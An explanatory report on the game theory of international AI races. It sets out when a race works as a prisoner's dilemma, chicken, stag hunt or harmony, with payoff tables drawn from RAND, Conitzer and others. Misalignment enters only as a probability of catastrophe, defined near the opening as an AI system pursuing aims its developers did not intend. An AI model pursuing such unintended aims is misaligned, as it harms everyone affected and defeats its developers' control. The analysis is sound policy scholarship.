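# When an AI race is a prisoner's dilemma and when it is chicken: thresholds of misalignment risk and lost safety

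## The two games and the four payoffs that tell them apart

In an AI race, rival companies or states each try to be the first to build very powerful AI, usually superintelligence, which means AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. Finishing first may bring wealth and military power. But a developer in a hurry does less safety work, which makes misalignment more likely. Misalignment here means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend, badly enough to cause a catastrophe for both the winner and the loser.

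Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, is a standard way to describe an AI race. Suppose two rival states can each race, developing AI at full speed with less safety work, or hold back. In some models holding back means developing slowly with full safety work, and in others it means not building AI at all. Commentators often call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side races although both would be better off if neither did. Critics reply that a large enough danger makes it a different game, such as chicken or the stag hunt. Who is right depends on how likely misalignment is, how much racing adds to that risk, how much racing speeds up development, and how bad a catastrophe is compared with losing.

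### Four payoffs

Two states that can each race or hold back can end up in four situations. A state's payoff is the value it places on a situation, and each of the four payoffs has a conventional name. The reward, R, is what a state gets when both hold back. The temptation, T, is what it gets by racing alone. The sucker's payoff, S, is what it gets by holding back while its rival races. The punishment, P, is what it gets when both race.

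| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | R | S |
| **State races** | T | P |

Racing may end in catastrophe, so modellers usually judge it by its expected value, which is the sum of each possible result's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 0 to a state, a successful lone race is worth 20, and a catastrophe is worth −80. If the chance of catastrophe is 5%, racing alone is worth 0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 80 = 15, which is better than holding back. At 20%, the expected gain and loss are both 16, so racing alone is worth 0, the same as holding back. At 30%, racing alone is worth −10, so the state does better to hold back even though it wants to win as much as before.

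All four payoffs matter, and it is easy to forget one. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) quotes a 1903 British army memorandum on rival railway building near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared three cases: only Britain builds, only Russia builds, or both build. He favoured building because, although it would waste money if both sides built, that was much better than Russia building alone. He never considered the case in which neither side built, and Jervis remarks that this omission strongly biased the analysis. People who argue "if we don't build it, they will" about AI make the same omission when they compare P with S and leave out R.

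### Two comparisons, four games

Assume for now that both states prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing (R > P). Two comparisons then determine which game they are in. Comparing T with R shows a state's best move if its rival holds back, and comparing S with P shows its best move if its rival races.

| Game | Best reply to restraint | Best reply to racing | Usual full ordering | Stable outcomes |
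|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Race (T > R) | Race (P > S) | T > R > P > S | Both race |
| Chicken | Race (T > R) | Hold back (S > P) | T > R > S > P | One races and the other holds back, either way round |
| Stag hunt | Hold back (R > T) | Race (P > S) | R > T ≥ P > S | Both hold back, or both race |
| Harmony | Hold back (R > T) | Hold back (S > P) | R > T > S > P | Both hold back |

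A stable outcome, or Nash equilibrium, is a pair of choices from which neither state gains by changing its own choice alone. (Chicken and the stag hunt each have another equilibrium, in which both states choose at random with particular odds.) The full payoff orderings also rest on three assumptions that suit a race with a shared catastrophe. The first is that a lone racer does better than its restrained rival, because both face the same danger and the racer is more likely to finish first. The second is that a restrained state does worse when its rival races than when both hold back. The third is that a racer does no better against another racer than against a restrained rival.

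The assumption that R is greater than P can fail. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a race over many rounds, in which each developer chooses safe or unsafe development in each round. In a single round, T is 2.4, P is 2, R is 1 and S is 0.6. Unsafe development is the better move whatever the other player does, as in a prisoner's dilemma. But in this game, which game theorists call deadlock, both players also do better when both are unsafe than when both are safe, so neither has a reason to negotiate.

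Over the whole race, two developers who always play safe can expect 59 each. Two who never play safe can expect 68 each, multiplied by the chance that a developer's accumulated risk does not wipe out its winnings. If the risk of losing those winnings is above about 13% (1 − 59/68), both would do better by always playing safe. In that experiment, the risk falls only on the developer who takes it. A misalignment catastrophe would fall on both, so the 13% threshold does not carry over, though a high enough risk can still make mutual safety better for both.

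### What turns on the label

Political scientists were comparing the prisoner's dilemma and chicken long before anyone applied them to AI. Glenn Snyder compared them in his 1971 article "'Prisoner's Dilemma' and 'Chicken' Models in International Politics", which Zagare (2018) calls seminal. Snyder and Paul Diesing later tested several theories of international crises against sixteen case studies. A later school, whose members the political scientist James Fearon calls "cooperation theorists", held that trade, finance, arms control and the environment may each have a different strategic structure, and that this structure crucially affects how far states can cooperate.

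In a prisoner's dilemma, a state does best by racing whether or not it believes its rival's promise to hold back. If it believes the promise, it gains by racing because T is greater than R. If it doesn't, it still races because P is greater than S. An agreement can hold only if something changes the payoffs, such as inspections and penalties heavy enough to pull T below R. W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory* finds the same ordering in the problem of paying for national defence, where every citizen would like the others to pay. Governments solve that problem with taxes, but rival states have no government above them to do the same.

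Repetition can encourage cooperation, because a state that expects to meet its rival again has something to lose by cheating. Jervis notes that an indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma can be analysed in terms similar to the stag hunt. But an AI race may not have a second round, because it could end in one side's lasting dominance or in a catastrophe for both.

Chicken takes its name from a dare in which two drivers steer at each other and the first to swerve loses face. According to O'Neill's *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War* (1990), in 1957 the philosopher Bertrand Russell used the dare as an analogy for the arms race, and in 1965 Anatol Rapoport turned it into the now-familiar table of payoffs. Chicken differs from the prisoner's dilemma only in the order of the two worst results, with a collision being worse than being the only one to swerve.

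With that small change, the best reply to a rival that has credibly committed to racing is to yield rather than race. Each state therefore wants to be the first to make a commitment that the other can see and doesn't expect it to reverse. If both commit to racing, each gets P, its worst payoff. Openly worrying about misalignment can also put a state at a disadvantage in this game, because its rival will expect it to yield.

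The stag hunt comes from a story by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters who work together can catch a stag, but if one of them runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter likes the joint hunt best, so assurance that the others will stay is enough to keep him in it. Jervis explains why cooperation can still fail. A partner might misunderstand the situation, act on impulse, or doubt a third member of the group, and voicing that doubt makes everyone else more likely to defect. States also face the problem that today's leaders cannot bind their successors.

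Jervis argues that the fear of receiving S, the payoff for being exploited, is the strongest driver of such situations. A state can wait to see what its rival does if it could survive being cheated, and otherwise has to move first. He illustrates this with the American debate over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought such a lead would make catastrophe "all but certain". Their disagreement over the size of S was enough to lead them to opposite policies.

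Scholars can disagree about which game a situation is. O'Neill reports that in 1987 Frank Zagare derived from a set of axioms that mutual nuclear deterrence is a prisoner's dilemma. A year later, Steven Brams and Marc Kilgour criticised those assumptions and concluded that it is chicken.

### The dispute over superintelligence

The best-known case against restraint is Leopold Aschenbrenner's *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, and thinks it could let its owner disable an enemy's nuclear forces. A lead of only months might then be decisive. He concludes that any arms control agreement in the early phase would be "extremely unstable", because "breakout", a sudden dash by one party, would be too tempting.

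Aschenbrenner contrasts this with the nuclear agreements of the 1980s, which left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so a side that secretly built more could not overwhelm the other. A world with no nuclear weapons would be far more fragile, since the first state to rebuild a few would dominate everyone else. He thinks a ban on superintelligence would be similarly fragile. He holds that T is far above R and S is far below P, so both comparisons match a prisoner's dilemma.

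Aschenbrenner acknowledges the risk of misalignment. He writes that the leader may need to slow down for six months at a critical point, and that two states racing neck and neck would have no margin for safety. He proposes that the United States and its allies build a lead of about two years and then, once it is clear who will win, offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs. That offer would raise S for the losing side, making yielding more bearable. The essay gives no figure for the chance that a lone racer loses control of its own system, so a reader cannot tell how far T is above R.

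Those who disagree start from that missing figure. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, have calculated a level of added risk at which the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer offers a simpler version with a single variable.

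In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) considers two players who each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement, a process in which an AI system designs a better one, which then designs a better one, and so on. Starting gives a player a benefit of 1 but causes expected damage r, which both players suffer in full. Expected damage is probability times severity, so a 10% chance of losing 15 times the benefit gives r = 1.5. If neither player starts, both get 0.

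Conitzer first assumes that the damage adds up, so two such processes cause damage of 2r. Then T is 1 − r, S is −r, P is 1 − 2r and R is 0. At r = 0.25 the game is deadlock, because both players start and both do better than if neither had. At r = 0.75 it is a prisoner's dilemma, with T at 0.25 and P at −0.5. At r = 1.5 it is harmony, because starting harms a player more than it benefits them, whatever the other does. The game is a prisoner's dilemma only when r is between 0.5 and 1.

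Conitzer then considers the opposite extreme, in which a second process adds no danger, perhaps because such processes either always end in disaster or never do, and nobody knows which. P then rises to 1 − r, the same as T, and the prisoner's dilemma disappears. Below r = 1 the game is deadlock, and above it a stag hunt. He compares the stag hunt to two neighbours in a duplex that may be highly flammable. If one of them lights candles, the house will burn or not regardless of what the other does, so the other might as well enjoy candles too. He finds it odd that anyone would end up there, and suggests that the most likely cause is habit, because developers have pushed ahead with safer systems for so long that everyone expects them to push ahead with this one.

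In this stag hunt, a player does better to hold back if the chance that the other will also hold back is greater than 1/r. This threshold is derived here and does not appear in Conitzer's article. It falls as the shared danger grows, from two-thirds at r = 1.5 to one-quarter at r = 4.

Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between his two extremes. If two processes together cause one and a half times the damage of one, the same algebra gives deadlock up to r = 0.67, a prisoner's dilemma from there to 1, a stag hunt from 1 to 2, and harmony beyond that. Aschenbrenner and his critics could therefore agree on the structure of the race and still disagree about which game it is, because they estimate the risk differently. Chicken requires the first racer to add little enough danger that racing alone is worthwhile, and the second to add so much that joining in is not. It appears nowhere in this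 range because the second racer never adds more danger than the first in Conitzer's versions.

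## RAND's model: from prisoner's dilemma to stag hunt

In Conitzer's example, each player keeps a benefit of 1 even if both start. But in a race between states, much of the benefit comes from finishing ahead of the other, and neither gets ahead if they speed up together. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), all at RAND, include this competition in their model in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can replace human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance, and their main example is the United States and China.

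Each country chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that shifts resources away from reducing risk. Restraint means slower and safer development. Neither country can prevent AGI, because the model assumes that exactly one of them will develop it.

### The first-mover gain

The country that develops AGI first receives A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same strategy, each has a 50% chance of finishing first. If only one accelerates, its chance rises to q. (RAND's own symbol is x, the chance that the slower country wins anyway, so q = 1 − x.) If at least one country accelerates, both pay a fixed cost c when AGI arrives. The four payoffs are:

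- R = (A + B)/2
- T = qA + (1 − q)B − c
- S = (1 − q)A + qB − c
- P = (A + B)/2 − c

Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of finishing first from 1/2 to q, and finishing first is worth A − B more than finishing second. The first-mover gain, before subtracting c, is therefore G = (q − 1/2)(A − B). Since T − R = G − c, a country whose rival holds back does better to accelerate only if G is greater than c.

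If its rival accelerates, a country gets P by accelerating too and S by not accelerating. Accelerating raises its chance of winning from 1 − q to 1/2, which is again worth G. Both payoffs include the cost c, which cancels out, so accelerating is always the better reply.

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and q is 0.8. Then G is 0.3 × 80 = 24, and the game changes when c passes 24.

| | c = 16 | c = 30 |
|---|---|---|
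| T (accelerates alone) | 68 | 54 |
| R (both hold back) | 60 | 60 |
| P (both accelerate) | 44 | 30 |
| S (holds back alone) | 20 | 6 |
| Game | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |

At c = 16, a country gains 8 by accelerating against a restrained rival, but both lose 16 if both accelerate. At c = 30, a country that accelerates alone loses 6, so mutual restraint is stable once the countries reach it, but so is mutual acceleration. This second case is a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

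The report's title mentions only the prisoner's dilemma, but the report does not estimate the values of A, B, x or c that would show which game the United States and China are in. *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), the RAND newsletter that announced the report, presents the dilemma as a possibility and cooperation as the alternative. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* describes the model as a bridge between two earlier schools, which treated the race as a prisoner's dilemma and as a trust dilemma (another name for the stag hunt), respectively.

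### What the cost measures

RAND's c covers misalignment, misuse such as the creation of new biological weapons, and instability between great powers that could lead to war. It is a single number, so comparing it with estimates of risk requires splitting it into a probability and a severity. If a catastrophe would lower each country's payoff by 200, c = 16 corresponds to a probability of 8%, c = 30 to 15%, and the crossing at c = 24 to 12%, the break-even risk.

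These probabilities are added risk. The model subtracts nothing from the payoffs when both countries follow the baseline strategy, so c measures only the danger that haste creates. Suppose careful development carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and hasty development 18%. The 10% lowers all four payoffs equally, so only the difference of 8 percentage points affects the countries' choices. That gives a c of 16, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. Someone who used the full 18% would get a c of 36 and wrongly conclude that the game was a stag hunt. So a person can believe AGI is very dangerous and still be describing a prisoner's dilemma, if they think most of the danger would remain under careful development.

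Changing the first-mover gain, G, can also move the crossing. If the winner shared enough of the benefits to raise B from 20 to 60, G would fall from 24 to 12. At c = 16, the payoff would then be 80 for mutual restraint and 76 for accelerating alone, so the prisoner's dilemma would become a stag hunt even though the danger had not changed. G also falls if cutting safety work gives a smaller head start. With B back at 20 and q at 0.6, G is 8.

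Cooperation can still be difficult past the threshold. In the stag hunt, a country does better to hold back only if it thinks the probability that its rival will too is greater than G/c (a formula derived here from RAND's payoffs). At c = 30 that probability is 80%, so a country that was 75% sure of its rival would still do better to accelerate. It falls to 50% at c = 48 and 10% at c = 240.

Both countries also have to recognise the danger. Abraham and colleagues assume that both assess it the same way, and list differing perceptions as a possible extension. Suppose the United States puts c at 30 and China puts it at 16. China accelerates whatever it expects the United States to do. If the United States knows this, its best reply is to accelerate too, since by its own estimate that gives it 30 rather than 6. One unconvinced country is therefore enough to cause the race, which supports RAND's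 emphasis on common knowledge of the risks.

### Racing over many rounds

Countries revise their AI policies as research progresses, so Abraham and colleagues also let them choose again each round. In every round, AGI has a fixed chance of arriving, which ends the game with the payoffs above. Otherwise, each country collects an interim return from the AI it already has, and that return depends on both countries' choices. Accelerating improves a country's odds of being first but does not bring AGI sooner.

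In the simpler version, each country keeps one strategy until the end. If the chance of AGI is 10% per round, the countries can expect nine rounds of interim returns before it arrives, so even a small difference in those returns can outweigh the difference between G and c. At c = 30, accelerating alone lowers a country's final payoff by 6. But if a lone accelerator earns 1 more per round than it would under mutual restraint, it can expect to gain 9 before AGI arrives, and restraint is no longer stable. If it earns 1 less per round, perhaps because hurried products cause accidents and scare off customers, restraint is stable even at c = 16.

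The other version lets countries react to what their rival has done. Under a "grim trigger" strategy, both hold back until one accelerates, after which both accelerate permanently. Abraham and colleagues conclude that this can sustain cooperation if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and interim returns are better when both hold back than when both accelerate.

The model's inequality also implies that the shared cost alone can be enough to deter cheating. Suppose interim returns are the same whatever the countries do. A country that breaks the agreement has better odds only until its rival responds, so it benefits only if AGI arrives in that one round. If the chance of that is 10%, the expected gain from cheating is 2.4 instead of 24. But cheating sets off a permanent race, which lowers the country's expected payoff by the full 16. Its expected payoff is then 60 + 2.4 − 16 = 46.4,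 compared with 60 for keeping the agreement. Cheating would be worthwhile only if the chance of AGI arriving in a round were above two-thirds (16/24).

A round is effectively the time a country needs to notice that its rival has accelerated and to respond. RAND's conclusions therefore depend heavily on verification, because a threat of punishment is useless against cheating that nobody detects. The calculation is probably too favourable to cooperation because it assumes that the odds return to 50–50 as soon as the rival responds. In practice, a country that had raced secretly for a year would keep much of its lead. If it kept its whole lead, so that q stayed at 0.8, cheating would again be worth the full 24 and would be worthwhile at c = 16. This scenario is close to the breakout that Aschenbrenner fears.

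Repetition is less helpful in a later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026). Root starts with a single prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other. Root then adds "wonder weapons" made possible by AGI, repeated play and the possibility of preemptive strikes, each of which makes the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation may appear once the model includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation. In both RAND publications, shared danger is a reason for rivals to cooperate.

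In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find the same switch in a race between firms. In their model, each firm advances its technology until it stops for good, and the chance of disaster depends only on the more advanced firm's technology. When the risk is low relative to the profits from going further, a firm continues whatever its rival does. When the risk is high, it prefers to stop if and only if its rival also stops. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither will go beyond a certain limit. If they find out slowly enough, racing until disaster can also be an equilibrium.

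Their results complicate the case for verification. Each firm in the model may also suspect that its rival is a "crazy type" that will never stop. When detection is faster, a firm loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself. At intermediate levels of trust, better monitoring can therefore eliminate an equilibrium in which both firms stop early, and the equilibrium returns only when detection becomes faster still.

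In a second model, from Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), firms can pause and resume while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster is possible only when the leading firm's capabilities are ahead of that research. In one equilibrium both firms always race, and in another the leader waits for safety research to catch up. Only the racing equilibrium exists at low levels of risk, both exist at intermediate levels, and only the waiting equilibrium exists at high levels. A firm that can hide its progress is harder to restrain because it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

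RAND's one-shot model has no equivalent of that last case, because mutual acceleration remains stable at any level of risk. One likely reason is that a leading firm in Fudenberg and Koh's model can reduce the danger by pausing, at least until its rival catches up, while a country in RAND's model does not reduce c at all by holding back when its rival accelerates.

### Why chicken never appears

Chicken requires S to be greater than P, which cannot happen in RAND's one-shot model. Once one country accelerates, both face the full cost, c, so the other adds nothing to the danger by accelerating too. P is therefore 24 higher than S whether c is 16, 30 or 3,000. The same is true of the candles in Conitzer's duplex, and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also concerns a catastrophe that a country cannot escape by letting its rival go first.

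For the same reason, no cost is high enough to turn RAND's game into harmony. Even at c = 3,000, mutual acceleration is still an equilibrium, though a country would abandon it if it saw more than a 0.8% chance (24/3,000) that its rival would hold back.

RAND's appendix gives conditions for chicken that Abraham and colleagues consider unrealistic. The slower country must be more likely to finish first, and either second place must be worth more than first or c must be negative, meaning that hasty development does good. The first combination does not produce chicken, because if haste makes a country more likely to finish second, and second place is worth more, the country still gains from haste and G is still positive.

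Holding back is the best reply to acceleration only if G is below zero, and accelerating is the best reply to restraint only if c is lower than G, so c must be negative. For example, with q = 0.4 and c = −10, R is 60, T is 62, P is 70 and S is 78. Each country then wants to do the opposite of the other, as in chicken. But both are better off when both accelerate than when both hold back, so mutual acceleration is not the worst outcome, as it is in chicken.

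The repeated version can also be a game of chicken, a result derived here from its payoffs. Suppose c is 16 and the countries expect nine rounds before AGI. Each earns 3 per round unless both accelerate, in which case they bid up the price of chips and engineers so far that neither earns anything. Over the whole race, T is 95, R is 87, S is 47 and P is 44, which makes the game chicken. Abraham and colleagues do not explore such cases. In their analysis of the grim trigger, they assume that a country facing permanent acceleration prefers to accelerate too.

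That version of chicken depends on the expense of a race, not on misalignment. Misalignment could produce chicken only if a second racer added to the danger, which RAND's model rules out by keeping c fixed. Abraham and colleagues list this among the model's limitations. They write that the game and the countries' strategies would change if two accelerating countries made catastrophe more likely than one does, but they do not work out how.

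## Adding the danger of a second racer: where chicken begins

A second racer may add danger of its own, if only because two developers in a close race tend to cut more safety work than one developer working alone. We can account for this with one change to the payoffs of Abraham and colleagues. The change and the algebra that follows from it are this report's own, not RAND's.

### Two risks in place of one cost

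Restraint and racing mean the same as in RAND's model, and one of the two countries still finishes first. Let p1 be the lone-racing risk, which is the probability of catastrophe if exactly one country races. Let p2 be the joint-racing risk, the probability of catastrophe if both do. A catastrophe costs each country D, in the same units as A and B, no matter whose system causes it. A lone race then has an expected cost of p1D and a joint race has an expected cost of p2D, and these replace RAND's fixed cost, c:

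- R = (A + B)/2
- T = qA + (1 − q)B − p1D
- S = (1 − q)A + qB − p1D
- P = (A + B)/2 − p2D

If its rival holds back, a country can win the first-mover gain, G, by racing, but it takes on an expected loss of p1D. Racing is worthwhile if p1 is below G/D. This ratio is the break-even risk, t, the added probability of catastrophe at which the expected loss equals the first-mover gain.

If the rival is already racing, the country also gains G by joining. It already faces a risk of p1, so joining adds only (p2 − p1)D to its expected loss. Holding back is the better reply if p2 − p1 is above t.

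Whether its rival pauses or races, a country compares t with the danger that its own racing would add. The first racer adds p1, and the second adds p2 − p1. The game is chicken if the first adds less than t and the second adds more than t. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* also has separate thresholds for pausing when the rival pauses and when the rival races, but none of its four strategic situations is called chicken.

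### The same prize in four games

With A still at 100, B at 20 and q at 0.8, G is again 24. If each country loses 400 in a catastrophe, the break-even risk is 24/400, or 6%. Different values of p1 and p2 now produce all four games.

| p1 | p2 | Added by second racer | T | R | S | P | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 8% | 4 points | 68 | 60 | 20 | 28 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 4% | 15% | 11 points | 68 | 60 | 20 | 0 | Chicken |
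| 8% | 12% | 4 points | 52 | 60 | 4 | 12 | Stag hunt |
| 8% | 20% | 12 points | 52 | 60 | 4 | −20 | Harmony |

In the chicken example, a country facing a restrained rival gets a payoff of 68 by racing and 60 by holding back. If the rival races, joining in would raise the country's chance of finishing first from 20% to 50%, which adds 24 to its payoff. It would also raise the chance of catastrophe by 11 percentage points, which subtracts 44. Racing would therefore leave the country with 0, so it does better to yield and get 20.

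The prisoner's dilemma and chicken in the table differ only in p2, the risk of catastrophe when both sides race, and the game changes from one to the other at 10%. Two governments could agree on the value of winning, the harm from a catastrophe and the danger of a lone race, and still disagree about which game they are in because one puts p2 at 9% and the other at 11%.

In RAND's appendix, harmony, where restraint is the only stable outcome and the best one for both countries, occurs only if the slower country is more likely to finish first. Here it occurs even though the faster country keeps its advantage. The first and second racers each add more than 6 points of risk, so restraint is each country's best choice whatever the other does.

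The value of second place affects the result as much as the risks do. Suppose losing the race meant subjection to the winner, so that B was −60 instead of 20. G would double to 48 and t to 12%. The 11 points of risk added by the second racer would no longer deter it, and the chicken example would become a prisoner's dilemma. If the winner instead shared enough to raise B to 60, t would fall to 3% and the same risks would give harmony.

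### The more-than-double rule

The haste multiplier, k = p2/p1, is the ratio of the joint-racing risk to the lone-racing risk, so the second racer adds (k − 1)p1 to the risk. Yielding to a racer is best if this added risk is above t, that is, if p1 is above t/(k − 1). Racing against a restrained rival is best if p1 is below t. Chicken requires both conditions, so p1 must lie between t/(k − 1) and t.

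That range is empty unless k − 1 is greater than 1. Chicken is therefore possible only if a joint race is more than twice as dangerous as a lone one. With t at 6%, the ranges of p1 are:

| k | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken | Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 6% | above 6% | never | never |
| 1.5 | below 6% | 6% to 12% | never | above 12% |
| 2 | below 6% | never | never | above 6% |
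| 3 | below 3% | never | 3% to 6% | above 6% |
| 4 | below 2% | never | 2% to 6% | above 6% |

RAND's original model has k = 1, and Conitzer's versions of recursive self-improvement run from k = 1 to k = 2.

When the estimated danger is near zero, the game is always a prisoner's dilemma, because racing seems worthwhile whatever the rival does. As the estimate rises, the next game depends on k. If k is below 2, racing against a restrained rival stops being worthwhile while racing against a racer still is, so the game becomes a stag hunt. If k is above 2, yielding to a racer becomes worthwhile while racing against a restrained rival still is, so the game becomes chicken. In either case, the game usually becomes harmony if the estimated danger rises far enough.

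The exception to that last step is a lone-racing risk so high that a second racer can add little to it. If one hasty project has a 95% chance of ending in catastrophe, another can add at most 5 percentage points. That is less than the break-even risk of 6%, so the game is a stag hunt again. Someone who thinks a single hasty project is almost certain to be fatal should therefore expect a country to race if its rival does, since yielding would hardly improve anyone's chances.

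Changing D shifts the risks at which the rule applies but leaves the rule the same. If D were 2,000 instead of 400, t would fall from 6% to 1.2%, and at k = 4 the range for chicken would be 0.4% to 1.2%, with the upper end still three times the lower. A worse catastrophe makes yielding to a racer more attractive, but it also makes racing alone less attractive, so by itself it is no reason to expect chicken.

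### If catastrophe destroys the prize, or restraint is also dangerous

The payoffs so far let a country keep A or B after a catastrophe and then subtract D. An extinct country has no use for first place, so it may be more realistic to suppose that a catastrophe wipes out the prize and leaves each country with −D. The payoffs for a lone and a joint race are then:

- T = (1 − p1)[qA + (1 − q)B] − p1D
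- S = (1 − p1)[(1 − q)A + qB] − p1D
- P = (1 − p2)(A + B)/2 − p2D

M stands for (A + B)/2, which is 60 in the example. Racing alone now beats mutual restraint if p1 < G/(M + D + G). Yielding to a racer beats joining in if (p2 − p1)(M + D) > (1 − p1)G. If p2 = k × p1, the second condition becomes p1 > G/[(k − 1)(M + D) + G].

The two limits have the same numerator, and their denominators differ only in the factor k − 1. As before, chicken is possible exactly when k is greater than 2, provided that a catastrophe is worse than the average result of careful development. The range for chicken is slightly lower because more is at stake. At k = 4 it is about 1.7% to 5.0%, compared with 2% to 6% when the prize survives. The chicken example is still chicken, with T = 64.6, R = 60, S = 18.6 and P = −9.

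Suppose there is some risk of catastrophe, p0, even if both sides develop slowly and do full safety work. The first racer then adds p1 − p0 to the risk instead of p1, and the second still adds p2 − p1. The game is chicken only if the first increase is below t and the second is above it, so the second racer must add more risk than the first.

The more-than-double rule applies to the risk that racing adds to the risk of careful development. Someone who applied it to total risk could miss a game of chicken. If the risk is 10% when both hold back, 14% when one races and 25% when both race, total risk is only 1.8 times as high when both race as when one does. But the first racer adds 4 percentage points and the second adds 11, as in the earlier example, so the added risk rises from 4 points to 15. Every payoff is 40 lower than in that example (T is 28, R is 20, S is −20 and P is −40), so their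 order is the same and the game is still chicken.

### Why two independent projects are not enough

People who want fewer AGI projects sometimes compare each project to a draw from an urn that contains a few disastrous balls. A second draw adds danger, but if the two draws are independent and equally risky, the added danger is never enough to produce chicken.

Both projects avoid catastrophe with probability (1 − p1)², so the joint-racing risk is 1 − (1 − p1)² = 2p1 − p1². Dividing by p1 gives k = 2 − p1, which is always below 2. At p1 = 4%, a joint race carries a risk of 7.84%, slightly less than double, because cases in which both projects would fail count as only one catastrophe.

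This has a precedent in the economics of safety. *You Can Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2002) considers two small neighbouring countries, each with a nuclear reactor. Safeguards prevent a meltdown at home, but a meltdown in either country would contaminate both, and a second one would make things no worse. An unprotected reactor has a 10% chance of melting down, and a meltdown costs each country 1,000. Safeguards are worth 100 to a country whose neighbour also has them, but only 90 if the neighbour has none, because they do not help if the neighbour's reactor melts down.

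If safeguards cost between 90 and 100, each country installs them if the other does and goes without them if the other doesn't install them, so the game is a stag hunt. In an AI race, the cost of safeguards corresponds to the first-mover gain that a country gives up by holding back. One country's carelessness weakens the other's reason to be careful, whereas in chicken it would have to strengthen that reason.

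Heal and Kunreuther contrast the reactors with acid rain, where one country's pollution simply adds to the other's. Cutting pollution is therefore worth the same to a country whatever its neighbour does. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the cut costs a country more than it gains itself but less than the two countries gain together. In this report's terms, k is exactly 2 for acid rain and 1.9 for the reactors.

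If AI projects have a break-even risk of 6% and fail independently, the game is a stag hunt only in a narrow range, where the lone-racing risk is between 6% and about 6.4%. The range is wider if the projects' failures are correlated. For example, two developers might rely on the same training method, and if it produces a misaligned system in one country, it probably will in the other. A second project then adds even less danger, and if the failures always coincide, k falls to 1, as in RAND's model.

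No other pattern of failures can produce chicken either. Even if the two projects could never fail together, the joint risk would be the sum of their separate risks, 2p1, and k would be 2. For k to be higher, each project must become more dangerous because the other is racing, or the two must interact to cause a catastrophe that neither would cause alone.

A small increase in each project's risk can be enough to make the race chicken. With a lone-racing risk of 4%, chicken begins when the joint-racing risk passes 10%. If the two projects fail independently, the joint risk reaches 10% when competition raises each project's risk from 4% to about 5.1%. The 15% joint risk in the chicken example corresponds to about 7.8% each. If their failures always coincided, each project's own risk would have to pass 10%. So whether a race is chicken may depend on how similar the rivals' methods are, as well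 as on how much competition makes them hurry.

The more independent projects there are in the race, the less risk each additional one adds. If nine projects are already under way and each has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is about 61%, and a tenth adds less than 4 percentage points. Heal and Kunreuther find the same pattern in computer networks, where a virus that enters through one machine can reach all the others. As the number of other unprotected machines grows, the incentive to protect one's own approaches zero. They also find that one participant, or a small group, can sometimes tip everyone else into being careful. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) extends the analysis to participants who differ from one another. Tipping offers some hope in a stag hunt, but in chicken a country that becomes more careful gives its rival more reason to race.

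### Which arguments about danger point to chicken

Many people who argue against racing warn that haste is dangerous without saying how much of the danger comes from the second racer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make several such arguments in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). If racing doubles the speed of development, safety researchers have half as long to work with the systems at each level of capability. Legislation, public debate and international negotiation are also slow, and states cannot speed them up at will. Both problems arise even when a country races alone, so they raise p1 and p2 together and give no particular reason to think that k is above 2.

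Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that fierce competition draws people and AI labour away from safety research and into building capabilities or fending off the rival. That can raise k, because the pressure is greater when a rival is close behind. It is less clear whether preventive war, another danger they list, raises k. A state that has fallen behind might attack a lone racer because it fears domination, in which case racing alone could be as likely to provoke a war as racing together.

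Their statements about the second racer conflict. They say that most of the risks are already present when only one's adversary is racing. If "most" means more than half of the added risk, then k is below 2 and the game cannot be chicken. But in their payoff table, they deduct the danger only from mutual racing, as if a lone race were safe.

The table begins as a prisoner's dilemma, with T at 4, R at 3, P at 2 and S at 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower P to 1 to represent the dangers of a race. They then lower T to 3, because they doubt that finishing first would bring complete domination. The result is on the border between the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, since a country whose rival holds back does equally well by racing or holding back. They warn readers not to put much weight on the numbers beyond their order. But even the order depends on how dangerous they think a joint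 race is, because if they had kept T at 4 and lowered P by more than 2, the game would have been chicken.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider the objection that a country whose rival is racing adds only slightly to the risk by joining in, while greatly reducing the rival's chance of domination. In other words, the objection is that p2 − p1 is small and G is large. They take no position on whether a country should race if its rival is certain to race regardless. They reply that no rival is certain to race, and that holding back makes a country's rival less likely to race.

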